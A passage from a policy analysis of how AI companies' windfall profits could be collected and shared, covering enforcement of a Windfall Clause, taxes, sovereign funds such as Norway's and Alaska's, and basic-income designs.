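All these remedies depend on the company obeying. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the rule of law might not hold against a company with a windfall, and they offer only partial safeguards, some much stronger than others.

The court chosen to enforce payment would need wide reach, reliable enforcement and power over something the company can't easily move, such as its data centres. A London judgment is much less useful if the data centres are in Texas and the company can spend years disputing whether it applies there. The court can also bypass the company by ordering its banks and customers to pay the distributor what they owe the company. Customers such as insurers or supermarket chains have little reason to defy a judge to protect their AI supplier.

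O'Keefe and colleagues would also make the company pay the distributor's legal costs. A company that withholds a $268 billion payment would presumably withhold those costs too, so it should put money for them in a separate account when it signs. A deposit of $1 billion would cover a very long case and is only 0.4% of one year's payment.

They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that helps the company in court. But the company could supply a weaker version, or read the distributor's questions to the AI and learn its arguments. A rival company's model running on the distributor's own computers would be safer, even if it was slightly less capable. Better AI also lets both sides file more arguments, which the same number of judges would have to hear.

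An ownership stake is the best of the safeguards because the distributor holds it before any dispute begins. O'Keefe and colleagues want the shares to carry no votes, so the distributor couldn't force the company to pay a dividend, but it would share in any dividend paid to other shareholders. If controlling shareholders moved the business into a new company, they would also be cheating pension funds and other investors, who can afford good lawyers.

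None of this would stop a company that could openly defy a government. Such a company could ignore tax bills too, so this is not much of a reason to prefer a tax to a Clause. A more likely danger is a company that stays within the law, appeals every decision and then offers to settle for a fraction of what it owes.

### Eight years in court

The European Union's tax case against Apple took ten years. The European Commission began investigating Apple's tax arrangements in Ireland in June 2014, and in August 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion plus interest. Apple and Ireland both appealed, Ireland because it wanted to protect its policy of attracting multinationals. By September 2018 Apple had paid €14.3 billion into an escrow account, to be held until the dispute ended. A lower EU court annulled the order in July 2020, but the EU's highest court restored it in September 2024.

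The table below shows how much a company's profit would have grown by each stage, starting from the August 2016 order, at the growth rates in the report's earlier examples.

| Stage of the Apple case | Years after the order | Slow (15% a year) | Gradual (50% a year) | Fast (profit triples each year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the money is in escrow | 2.1 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| First court judgment | 3.9 | 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 70 times |
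| Final judgment | 8.0 | 3.1 times | 26 times | No company could grow this fast for so long |

A sum equal to the company's annual profit at the time of the order would be a third of its annual profit by the final judgment in the slow case, but only 4% in the gradual case. In the fast case, the takeoff could be over before the first judgment.

Contract disputes can be shorter but end worse for the winner. In early 1984 the oil company Pennzoil sued Texaco for interfering with its agreement to buy part of Getty Oil. A Texas jury awarded Pennzoil $10.5 billion in November 1985. Texaco appealed, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and paid $3 billion in April 1988, less than a third of the award.

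A company can also profit from paying late. If it owes $100 billion and pays four years late with simple interest of 8% a year, it pays $132 billion. If it earned 15% a year on the money in the meantime, it would have $175 billion, and at 50% a year it would have $506 billion. Apple's escrow account, which held mostly safe bonds, was still worth about €14 billion at the end, while Apple's share price had risen roughly fourfold. A contract that fixed the debt as a number of shares would remove most of the gain from waiting.

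Time limits can also protect the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that shareholders in a Delaware company have about three years from the signing to challenge the Clause, and that later payments don't restart this period. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a shipping contract from 1986, and the court rejected their argument that each new payment was a new wrong. Shareholders would therefore be too late to challenge the Clause if the windfall arrives ten years after the signing, but they could still sue if it arrives after two, with trillions of dollars at stake.

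### What must be in place beforehand

Under fast takeoff, a protection has to work without a final judgment and without the company's cooperation. A court can still punish the company afterwards, but probably too late to help people who have lost their jobs.

Cash in escrow meets this condition, but it is hard to decide how much to hold. Suppose the escrow account in the earlier illustration of how companies cross the brackets always holds an amount equal to the last payment. When the company's profit passes 1% of GWP, the account covers 70% of the next payment in the slow case, 19% in the gradual case and 3% in the fast case.

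Shares held by a trustee gain value as the company grows. A company earning $2.56 trillion a year and valued at ten times its profit would be worth $25.6 trillion, so one year's payment of $268 billion would equal about 1% of its shares. A trustee holding 8% could cover the payments due during a dispute as long as Apple's. The company could issue these shares when it signs. They would carry no votes or dividends unless it missed a payment, and the trustee would return them if no windfall came by an agreed date. Existing shareholders would therefore give up very little unless the company missed a payment, in which case the trustee could raise cash by borrowing against the shares.

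| Protection | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with a trustee | Useful, but the company can add them later | Essential from the day of signing | Worthless if the business moves to another company |
| Cash in escrow | Covers most of the next payment | Covers almost none of it | Has to grow as fast as profit |
| Payments on account | Once a year is enough | Every quarter or month, before anyone settles the final bill | Depend on the company's own figures |
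| Audit rights | Yearly accounts usually suffice | Continuous access to accounts, internal AI use and planned sales | Companies may refuse |
| Ban on sales to buyers that haven't signed | Useful | Essential, with notice of any sale | An innocent buyer may keep what it bought |

The other protections depend on audit rights, because a trustee can't act on a missed payment or a secret sale it doesn't know about. According to the series, a company probably wouldn't accept the monitoring this requires. One compromise is an independent auditor who sees everything but tells the distributor only what the company owes and whether it has broken a term.

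A government can require a company to pay a disputed tax before the case ends. The UK has had this power over users of certain tax-avoidance schemes since 2014. A windfall tax with the same rule would leave the company with much less to gain from appeals, although the government would have to refund the money with interest if it lost.

### Moving abroad

A company can't cancel a contract by moving to another country, although moving can make the contract harder to enforce. But it may escape future taxes altogether.

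Many countries charge an exit tax on the rise in value of assets that a company takes with it when it moves abroad. If a developer moves models and patents worth $500 billion, an exit tax of 21% raises $105 billion. If they turn out to be worth $5 trillion two years later, the country has missed out on another $945 billion in tax. An early sale creates the same problem, and one possible answer is to adjust the price afterwards. US tax law already does something similar when a company transfers patents to a foreign affiliate, by requiring the payments to reflect the income that the patents actually produce.

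The Sanders bill would continue to treat many departing companies as American. Under the U.S. Senate text, a foreign company that acquires substantially all of an American AI company is covered if the American company's former shareholders own more than half of the new company. It is also covered if its managers work mainly in the United States and at least 25% of its staff, payroll, assets or income is there. The bill exempts a company with substantial business in its new home country. Under the regulations the bill relies on, that generally means a quarter of staff, payroll, assets and income, and few small tax havens could supply a quarter of an AI company's customers. A company could more easily escape the rule by leaving before its AI sales reach $200 million.

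The bill would also require businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI products or services in a year to report the seller to the tax authority. This would make sales hard to hide but wouldn't reveal the seller's internal use of its own AI. The penalty for not filing a return is $1 million, which is trivial for a company worth $1 trillion.

The penalty for underpaying is severe and badly drafted. Suppose a company with 900 million shares owes the fund another 900 million. If it mistakenly hands over only 890 million, the fund ends up with about 60% of the company instead of 50%. If it hands over nothing, a literal reading gives the fund 71%. Honest mistakes would be very expensive, and a company that valued its independence would have strong reason to fight.

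### The global minimum tax

Governments designed the 15% global minimum tax to discourage companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. It covers corporate groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a company books $100 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the rules add a top-up tax of roughly 10%, or $10 billion. That country can collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

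Groups with a US parent are exempt from the two cross-border steps for financial years starting in 2026 or later, in recognition of the United States' own minimum taxes, according to *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) by the accounting firm EY. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates the rules, announced the deal in January. The deal has the support of 147 members, and only the United States qualified at the time, according to the accounting network RSM. Each country's own top-up tax still applies to American companies, as Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains.

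Critics disagree about how much of the global minimum tax is left. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, prefer the weaker system to none. Other countries still have their domestic taxes, so Alex Cobham, chief executive of the campaign group Tax Justice Network, goes too far when he says in its *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms* that they have forfeited their right to tax businesses operating within their borders. But he has identified the problem that matters most for AI, which is that only the United States can now make up the difference if a US developer books its profit in a country with low taxes and no top-up of its own.

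The minimum tax is also a poor way to share a windfall, because the money goes to the countries where companies book their profits. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfall revenue (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). A country whose residents buy AI from a foreign developer has no profit to top up if the developer reports none in that country.

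The tax has also been slow to take effect. Countries agreed on it in 2021, the first national laws took effect around the start of 2024, and companies went through the first global filing season only this year (Bramwell, *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season*, 2026). A review of how the rules work will conclude in 2029 (OECD, *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium*, 2026). At that pace, a new agreement on AI profits might just arrive in time for a gradual takeoff.

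### Countries without a leading lab

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the country that hosts a successful company to receive most of the benefits, because not every other country will find a way to tax it. Countries are still negotiating international tax rules, but neither of two current efforts would produce money soon. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some United Nations members support a duty to renegotiate tax treaties, and Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the OECD has to plan further work on digital taxation.

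In the meantime, a country can collect from its own residents. Brazil could require local businesses to withhold 10% of what they pay a foreign AI developer, which would raise $1 billion on sales of $10 billion without a foreign court's help. The developer might charge more or threaten to leave, and its government might retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A group of countries that made up a third of a developer's sales would be much harder to threaten, but they would need to agree on the tax before any of them depended on the developer's AI.

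Owning shares avoids much of this conflict. Norway hosts no leading AI lab, but its oil fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. A 1.5% stake in a company worth $25.6 trillion would be worth $384 billion, and Norway wouldn't need a tax treaty to hold it. Most countries can't afford such a fund. For them, a Windfall Clause is worth most if an international trustee already holds shares for them in a country whose jurisdiction the company can't easily leave.

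## Paying out the money

An international trustee that holds shares for many countries still has to decide who gets the money, in what form and how soon. The 2020 report left most of this for later, but O’Keefe and colleagues listed four criteria for a distributor:

- effectiveness: each dollar does as much good as possible, or at least reduces the harm that AI causes
- accountability: nobody can divert the money to corrupt or narrow purposes
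- legitimacy: everyone who should benefit has some say in how the distributor uses the money
- company buy-in: companies still have a reason to sign

These criteria can conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere may reject a scheme that gives them nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a set amount for projects in every country, perhaps in proportion to population. Companies would sign more readily if they could influence the spending, but accountability rules exist to limit that influence.

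The report also sketches three distributors.

| Distributor | Who decides | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | Projects with good evidence that they improve lives cheaply |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees, whom beneficiaries can hold to account in court | An equal claim for every living person |
| AI for Good Fund | A board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives | The results of research teams that apply AI to health, the environment and infrastructure |

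The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund has the strictest safeguards. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. That is a slow way to spend $268 billion a year, or more than $5 billion a week. By comparison, the Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year. Under slow takeoff, the fund could expand its grantmaking gradually. Under fast takeoff, equal cash payments would be quicker because nobody would have to choose projects, but the trust would need a way to find and pay eight billion people.

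### Cash, services, capital or AI

Instead of cash, a government could offer free services, such as housing and health care, or give people capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think such schemes differ mainly in how much control people get over the capital that produces the income. With a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, people have control only through their votes in elections. A public wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends from companies that move abroad. If people own the shares themselves, they don't depend on the state to pass the dividends on.

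Control matters if a government that no longer needs people's work might stop supporting them. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring. Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of US retirement benefits to the belief that retirees earned them by working, and people who had never had a job couldn't claim to have earned their benefits that way.

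Anyone who receives cash can buy shares with it, but many would spend it all, and those who receive shares may sell them too soon. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* describes how Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Most people didn't know what the vouchers were worth and needed money, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became enormously rich. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it explained its scheme to the public and had a more stable economy, although insiders there also stripped assets from some companies. A temporary ban on selling would stop people from selling too soon, but they would also need cash while the ban lasted.

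Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans on how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. More chose guaranteed public jobs (39%) than monthly cash payments (31%). Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people would suit a public jobs programme, because some of the work needs little training or equipment. But a government would need time to organise millions of care jobs, so in a fast takeoff cash payments would have to come first.

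Developers could also share AI itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. Access is cheap to give because the price of a given level of AI performance falls so quickly, but this also means its cash value doesn't last. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, an AI allowance that costs $1,000 today will cost $77 next year. The allowance may still be very useful to a student or a small business, but they can't pay rent with it. It is also worth little to people without affordable electricity, reliable internet, devices and basic skills, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls prerequisites.

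### What a basic income would cost

At 5% a year, the $7 trillion Sanders fund would pay out $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 345 million Americans. Dynan and colleagues consider a basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. It would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

To pay each of N people an amount b a year, a fund that pays out a fraction p of its value a year has to be worth N × b / p. The table below applies this to the United States, with p at 5% and GDP at about $32 trillion.

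| | Today's economy | Economy doubles, same payment | Economy and payment both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per person | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly cost | $5.2 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $10.4 trillion |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| Fund needed | $104 trillion | $104 trillion | $207 trillion |
| Fund as a multiple of GDP | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The fund would have to be about 15 times as large as the one in the Sanders bill. All the shares in the companies that the bill covers are worth about $14 trillion, less than a seventh of what the fund would need. Growth makes the basic income easier to afford only if the payment rises more slowly than the economy. If the payment stayed at $15,000 while average income doubled, people who depended on it would become much poorer relative to everyone else.

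The payout also depends on capital's share of income. Without AI, US capital would earn about $7.6 trillion in 2030 after replacement costs, so the public would need to own roughly two-thirds of the country's capital to pay everyone $15,000 from its income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital earns about $15 trillion and owning a third would be enough. In the model from Nayebi (2025), *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, AI has to become five or six times as productive as existing automation before its profits can pay for a basic income of 11% of GDP without new taxes or new jobs.

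A yearly levy could raise the money without a fund. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all US taxes would take a consumption tax of 37.5%. On that basis, raising an extra 16% of GDP would take a consumption tax of roughly 24% on top of existing taxes, but someone with average spending would get all of the extra tax back as basic income.

A fund also has to choose between paying out money now and growing. If it earns a return r and pays out a fraction p, it grows by about r − p a year. With no payouts, a $7 trillion fund would take 55 years to reach $104 trillion at a 5% return after inflation, 19 years at 15%, and less than seven at 50%. If it earned 5% and paid out 5%, it would stay at about $7 trillion.

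### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska both turned oil into public wealth funds, but they chose different payout rules.

| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| First deposit | 1996 | 1977 |
| Value per resident | Over $350,000 | About $110,000 |
| Withdrawals | About 3% of the fund a year over time | Up to 5% of its average value over several years |
| Use | Public services, through the government budget | State budget and a yearly cash dividend |
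| Who sets the yearly amount | Parliament, guided by the 3% rule | State legislature |

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, present Norway as a model of sharing wealth broadly and across generations. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, yet it made the first deposit into its oil fund 27 years after its first big discovery in 1969. A US fund with as much money per person would be worth over $120 trillion, enough for the $15,000 basic income at a 5% payout. At Norway's 3%, it would pay about $10,700 per person. The most successful fund of this kind could therefore just about support a modest basic income, after three decades of saving and very high taxes on a rich resource. The 3% is a guideline, and the government spent more in 2020 to help people through the pandemic.

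Alaska began paying dividends in 1982, five years after the first deposit. In 2025, more than 600,000 people received $1,000 each, according to *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (Alaska Department of Revenue, 2025). The fund was worth $83 billion (Fortune, 2025), so the 5% limit allowed withdrawals of roughly $4 billion. Dividends used about $0.6 billion of that, and most of the rest paid for state government.

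A formula based on the fund's earnings used to set Alaska's dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and payments fell from $2,072 to $1,022. Politicians have set the amount ever since. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. In April 2026 the state House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend and more money for schools (KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)), but the final payment was $1,200. People can't plan around an income that changes this much. Norway's fund pays for public services, which are steadier, but citizens can't tell what the fund paid for, so they may defend it less strongly.

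Stronger legal rights can protect a dividend. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 of casino revenue twice a year. Tribal law guarantees these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they are adults.

Alaska also provides the best evidence on whether permanent payments to everyone make people stop working. A 2022 study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, which Dynan and colleagues cite, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. It found no fall in the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment didn't fall is that Alaskans spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff.

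We can infer little from this evidence about payments large enough to live on. A recent American experiment by Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested payments closer to that size, $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Dynan and colleagues add that a government might not mind people working less if the economy were permanently short of jobs.

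Both funds are useful precedents for a slow takeoff. They show that a government can save a windfall for decades, and that a yearly payment can continue after the government drops the formula used to set it. But neither fund was ever the main source of income for people who had just lost their jobs, and Alaska cut its dividend when the state was short of money.

### Paying before the fund has grown

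In a fast takeoff, people need money before a fund can support everyone. The cheapest solution is to pay fewer people, such as only the unemployed. At 12% unemployment, about 20 million of the 170 million people in the US labour force would be out of work. The $350 billion needed to give every American $1,000 would give each unemployed person about $17,000.

Payments to the unemployed alone miss people who have stopped looking for work or had to take a large pay cut. A negative income tax would cover them. Suppose it pays $15,000, minus 50 cents for every dollar someone earns. A person with no earnings gets $15,000, one who earns $10,000 gets $10,000 on top, and one who earns $30,000 gets nothing. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* recommends starting from a policy of this kind, after an automated, multi-agent assessment of 24 options. Such an assessment is weaker evidence than a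 trial, but a negative income tax works at any takeoff speed, because it gradually becomes a basic income as more people lose their earnings, without a new law.

It needs up-to-date records, though. If payments depend on last year's tax return, someone who earned $90,000 last year and lost their job in January gets nothing until the following year. Britain avoids most of this delay by adjusting its main benefit every month, using employers' payroll reports.

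A government could also borrow against the growth it expects. Two years of the $15,000 basic income would add $10.4 trillion to US federal debt, which is now about equal to GDP. Ignoring inflation and all other borrowing, the total debt would be 96% of GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 and 125% in its modest one. The loan is therefore affordable if the fast takeoff happens but very expensive if it stops halfway. Interest rates would probably rise with growth, and each extra percentage point on the total debt would eventually cost over $400 billion a year.

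Borrowing to pay only the unemployed is much safer. Two years of payments at $350 billion a year would create a debt equal to 10% of a $7 trillion fund. If the fund's shares then lost 80% of their value, the fund could still repay the debt, but doing so would take half of what remained.

Rules that steady payments in normal times also hold them down when a fund grows quickly. Suppose a fund is worth $1 trillion for three years, then $3 trillion, then $9 trillion. It would pay $450 billion at 5% of its current value, but only $150 billion at 5% of its five-year average, which is roughly the rule Alaska uses. A designer could keep the average for ordinary years and allow larger payments when unemployment is very high.

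The pandemic showed how fast governments can deliver money. Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult on March 27, 2020, and the first deposits arrived about two weeks later. By early June the tax authority had made 159 million payments worth $267 billion. Nearly 1.1 million of them, worth only about $1.4 billion, went to people who had died. A worse failure was that the tax authority had no current details for many of the poorest Americans, who don't file tax returns. In September it was still writing to about nine million people who might have missed their payment.

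Unemployment benefits went much less smoothly. Many state computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Congress also extended benefits to the self-employed, whose earnings were hard to check. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated unemployment fraud at $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

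A flat payment to everyone is therefore the easiest to deliver quickly, but it costs more than paying only those who need it most. A government can ease this trade-off by building the records before it needs them. A small yearly dividend, even $50 a person, would give it working payment details for almost everyone. Poorer countries can do this too. In April 2020 Togo started paying informal workers through their mobile phones and reached several hundred thousand people within weeks.

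### Rent and electricity when incomes jump

Money helps less if the things people need most become more expensive. Suppose every household in a town earns $45,000 and spends a third of it, $15,000, on rent. A new payment of $15,000 raises each household's income to $60,000. If they still spend a third on rent and nobody builds any homes, rents rise to $20,000, and landlords end up with $5,000 of each payment.

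Payments push up a town's rents only if they raise total spending. If they replace lost wages, or if a tax takes the same amount from other people in the town, rents needn't rise much overall. Payments funded by borrowing or by newly valuable shares are more likely to raise them. In a slow takeoff, builders can respond by adding homes, but in a two-year takeoff they may be busy with data centres, which also compete with households for electricity.

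Yelizarova hopes that AI will make goods cheap enough for even modest payments to buy a lot. That is plausible for tutoring or legal advice, but AI can't create more land in city centers. Expensive energy already affects Alaska's dividend. The 2026 payment included $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

Linking payments to the cost of living protects recipients, but it also pushes rents up if homes are scarce. Permits for more homes and power stations can ease the shortage, provided governments grant them years ahead. A tax on land value could recover much of what landlords gain in the meantime, and it wouldn't discourage building, since the land is there anyway.

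### Sharing before the windfall

Some critics think all these schemes start too late. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that by the time a company earns 1% of gross world product, its owners may have enough power to overturn or ignore a Windfall Clause. They propose "predistribution", which means spreading skills, ownership and access to computing power beforehand so that fewer people need help later. They also doubt that governments would let a company grow so large, since the United States broke up the Bell telephone company when its revenue was a much smaller share of the world economy.

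One of their figures greatly understates how much a company would give away under the Clause. They write that a company with profits of 10% of gross world product would give away about 1.81% of those profits. The correct figure is 1.81% of gross world product, or about 18% of the profits. Their main argument still holds, because the company would keep over four-fifths of its enormous profits.

In their later article, Huang and Manning add that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. If AI companies paid most of the tax and citizens mainly received benefits, citizens' bargaining power would weaken. They cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and cheap loans for homes and businesses instead of just an income. They think a basic income could do something similar if it came early enough for people to invest in skills and tools.

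Education and training may take too long to help in a fast takeoff. A child who starts school this year won't finish until the late 2030s, and even a two-year course begun today might end after the takeoff. Training also helps only if employers still want the skill. Bargaining power depends on demand for workers too, since a strike achieves little against a company that can run without its staff. But a government can transfer shares in a day, and they become more valuable as work becomes less so. All of Huang and Manning's measures make sense under slow takeoff. Under fast takeoff, the useful part of their programme is broad ownership, together with cash for people who can't wait for their shares to grow in value. Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may still be necessary.

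### One country or everyone

The Sanders fund would pay only Americans, about $1,000 each a year. If its $350 billion a year were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $440 a year, or $1.20 a day. That would raise their incomes by at least 40%, whereas $1,000 would add little to most Americans' incomes.

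Other countries have a claim to the money both because they need it and because AI draws on the work of all humanity. Yelizarova adds that countries that depend on cheap labour or money sent home by workers abroad may lose both sources of income. These countries often have too little tax revenue to support people who lose their jobs, and no AI company to tax. Yelizarova would start with an income floor for the poorest communities and extend it as the money grew.

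Governments of poorer countries want more than money. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for their fair inclusion in decisions about AI. A global fund run from Washington or San Francisco could pay them generously and still leave them dependent. Rivalry between the United States and China also makes sharing harder. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes how that rivalry already influences who gets AI's benefits. Either government might use payments to reward its allies.

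No global fund exists yet. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* described plans for one in which everyone on earth would own a share and the most vulnerable would be paid first. In late 2024, the institute began turning the project into a separate nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust. The nonprofit now mostly helps governments prepare, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a policy accelerator. The nonprofit has published a catalogue of policies and wants to support preparedness plans for individual countries.

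In August 2026 OpenAI gave the trust one of 14 grants totaling $1 million in cash. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the trust will expand working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and start one on international coordination. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because national governments hold the power to tax. But the list includes no group for Africa or South Asia, where most of the world's poorest people live, and OpenAI, which might one day owe windfall money, is paying for part of the work.

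The case for national sharing is mainly political. American voters can create a fund, and they are more likely to defend one that pays them. A rule that also sent some money abroad might keep most of that support. If the Sanders fund sent a tenth of its payout abroad, each American would give up about $100 a year, and the 800 million poorest people would get about $44 each. Voters would find this easiest to accept before the fund held any money, as with the Windfall Clause. Under slow takeoff, the foreign share could start small and rise as the fund grew. Under fast takeoff, foreign governments would be asking for a share while millions of Americans were losing their jobs, so the law that created the fund would need to set the percentage.
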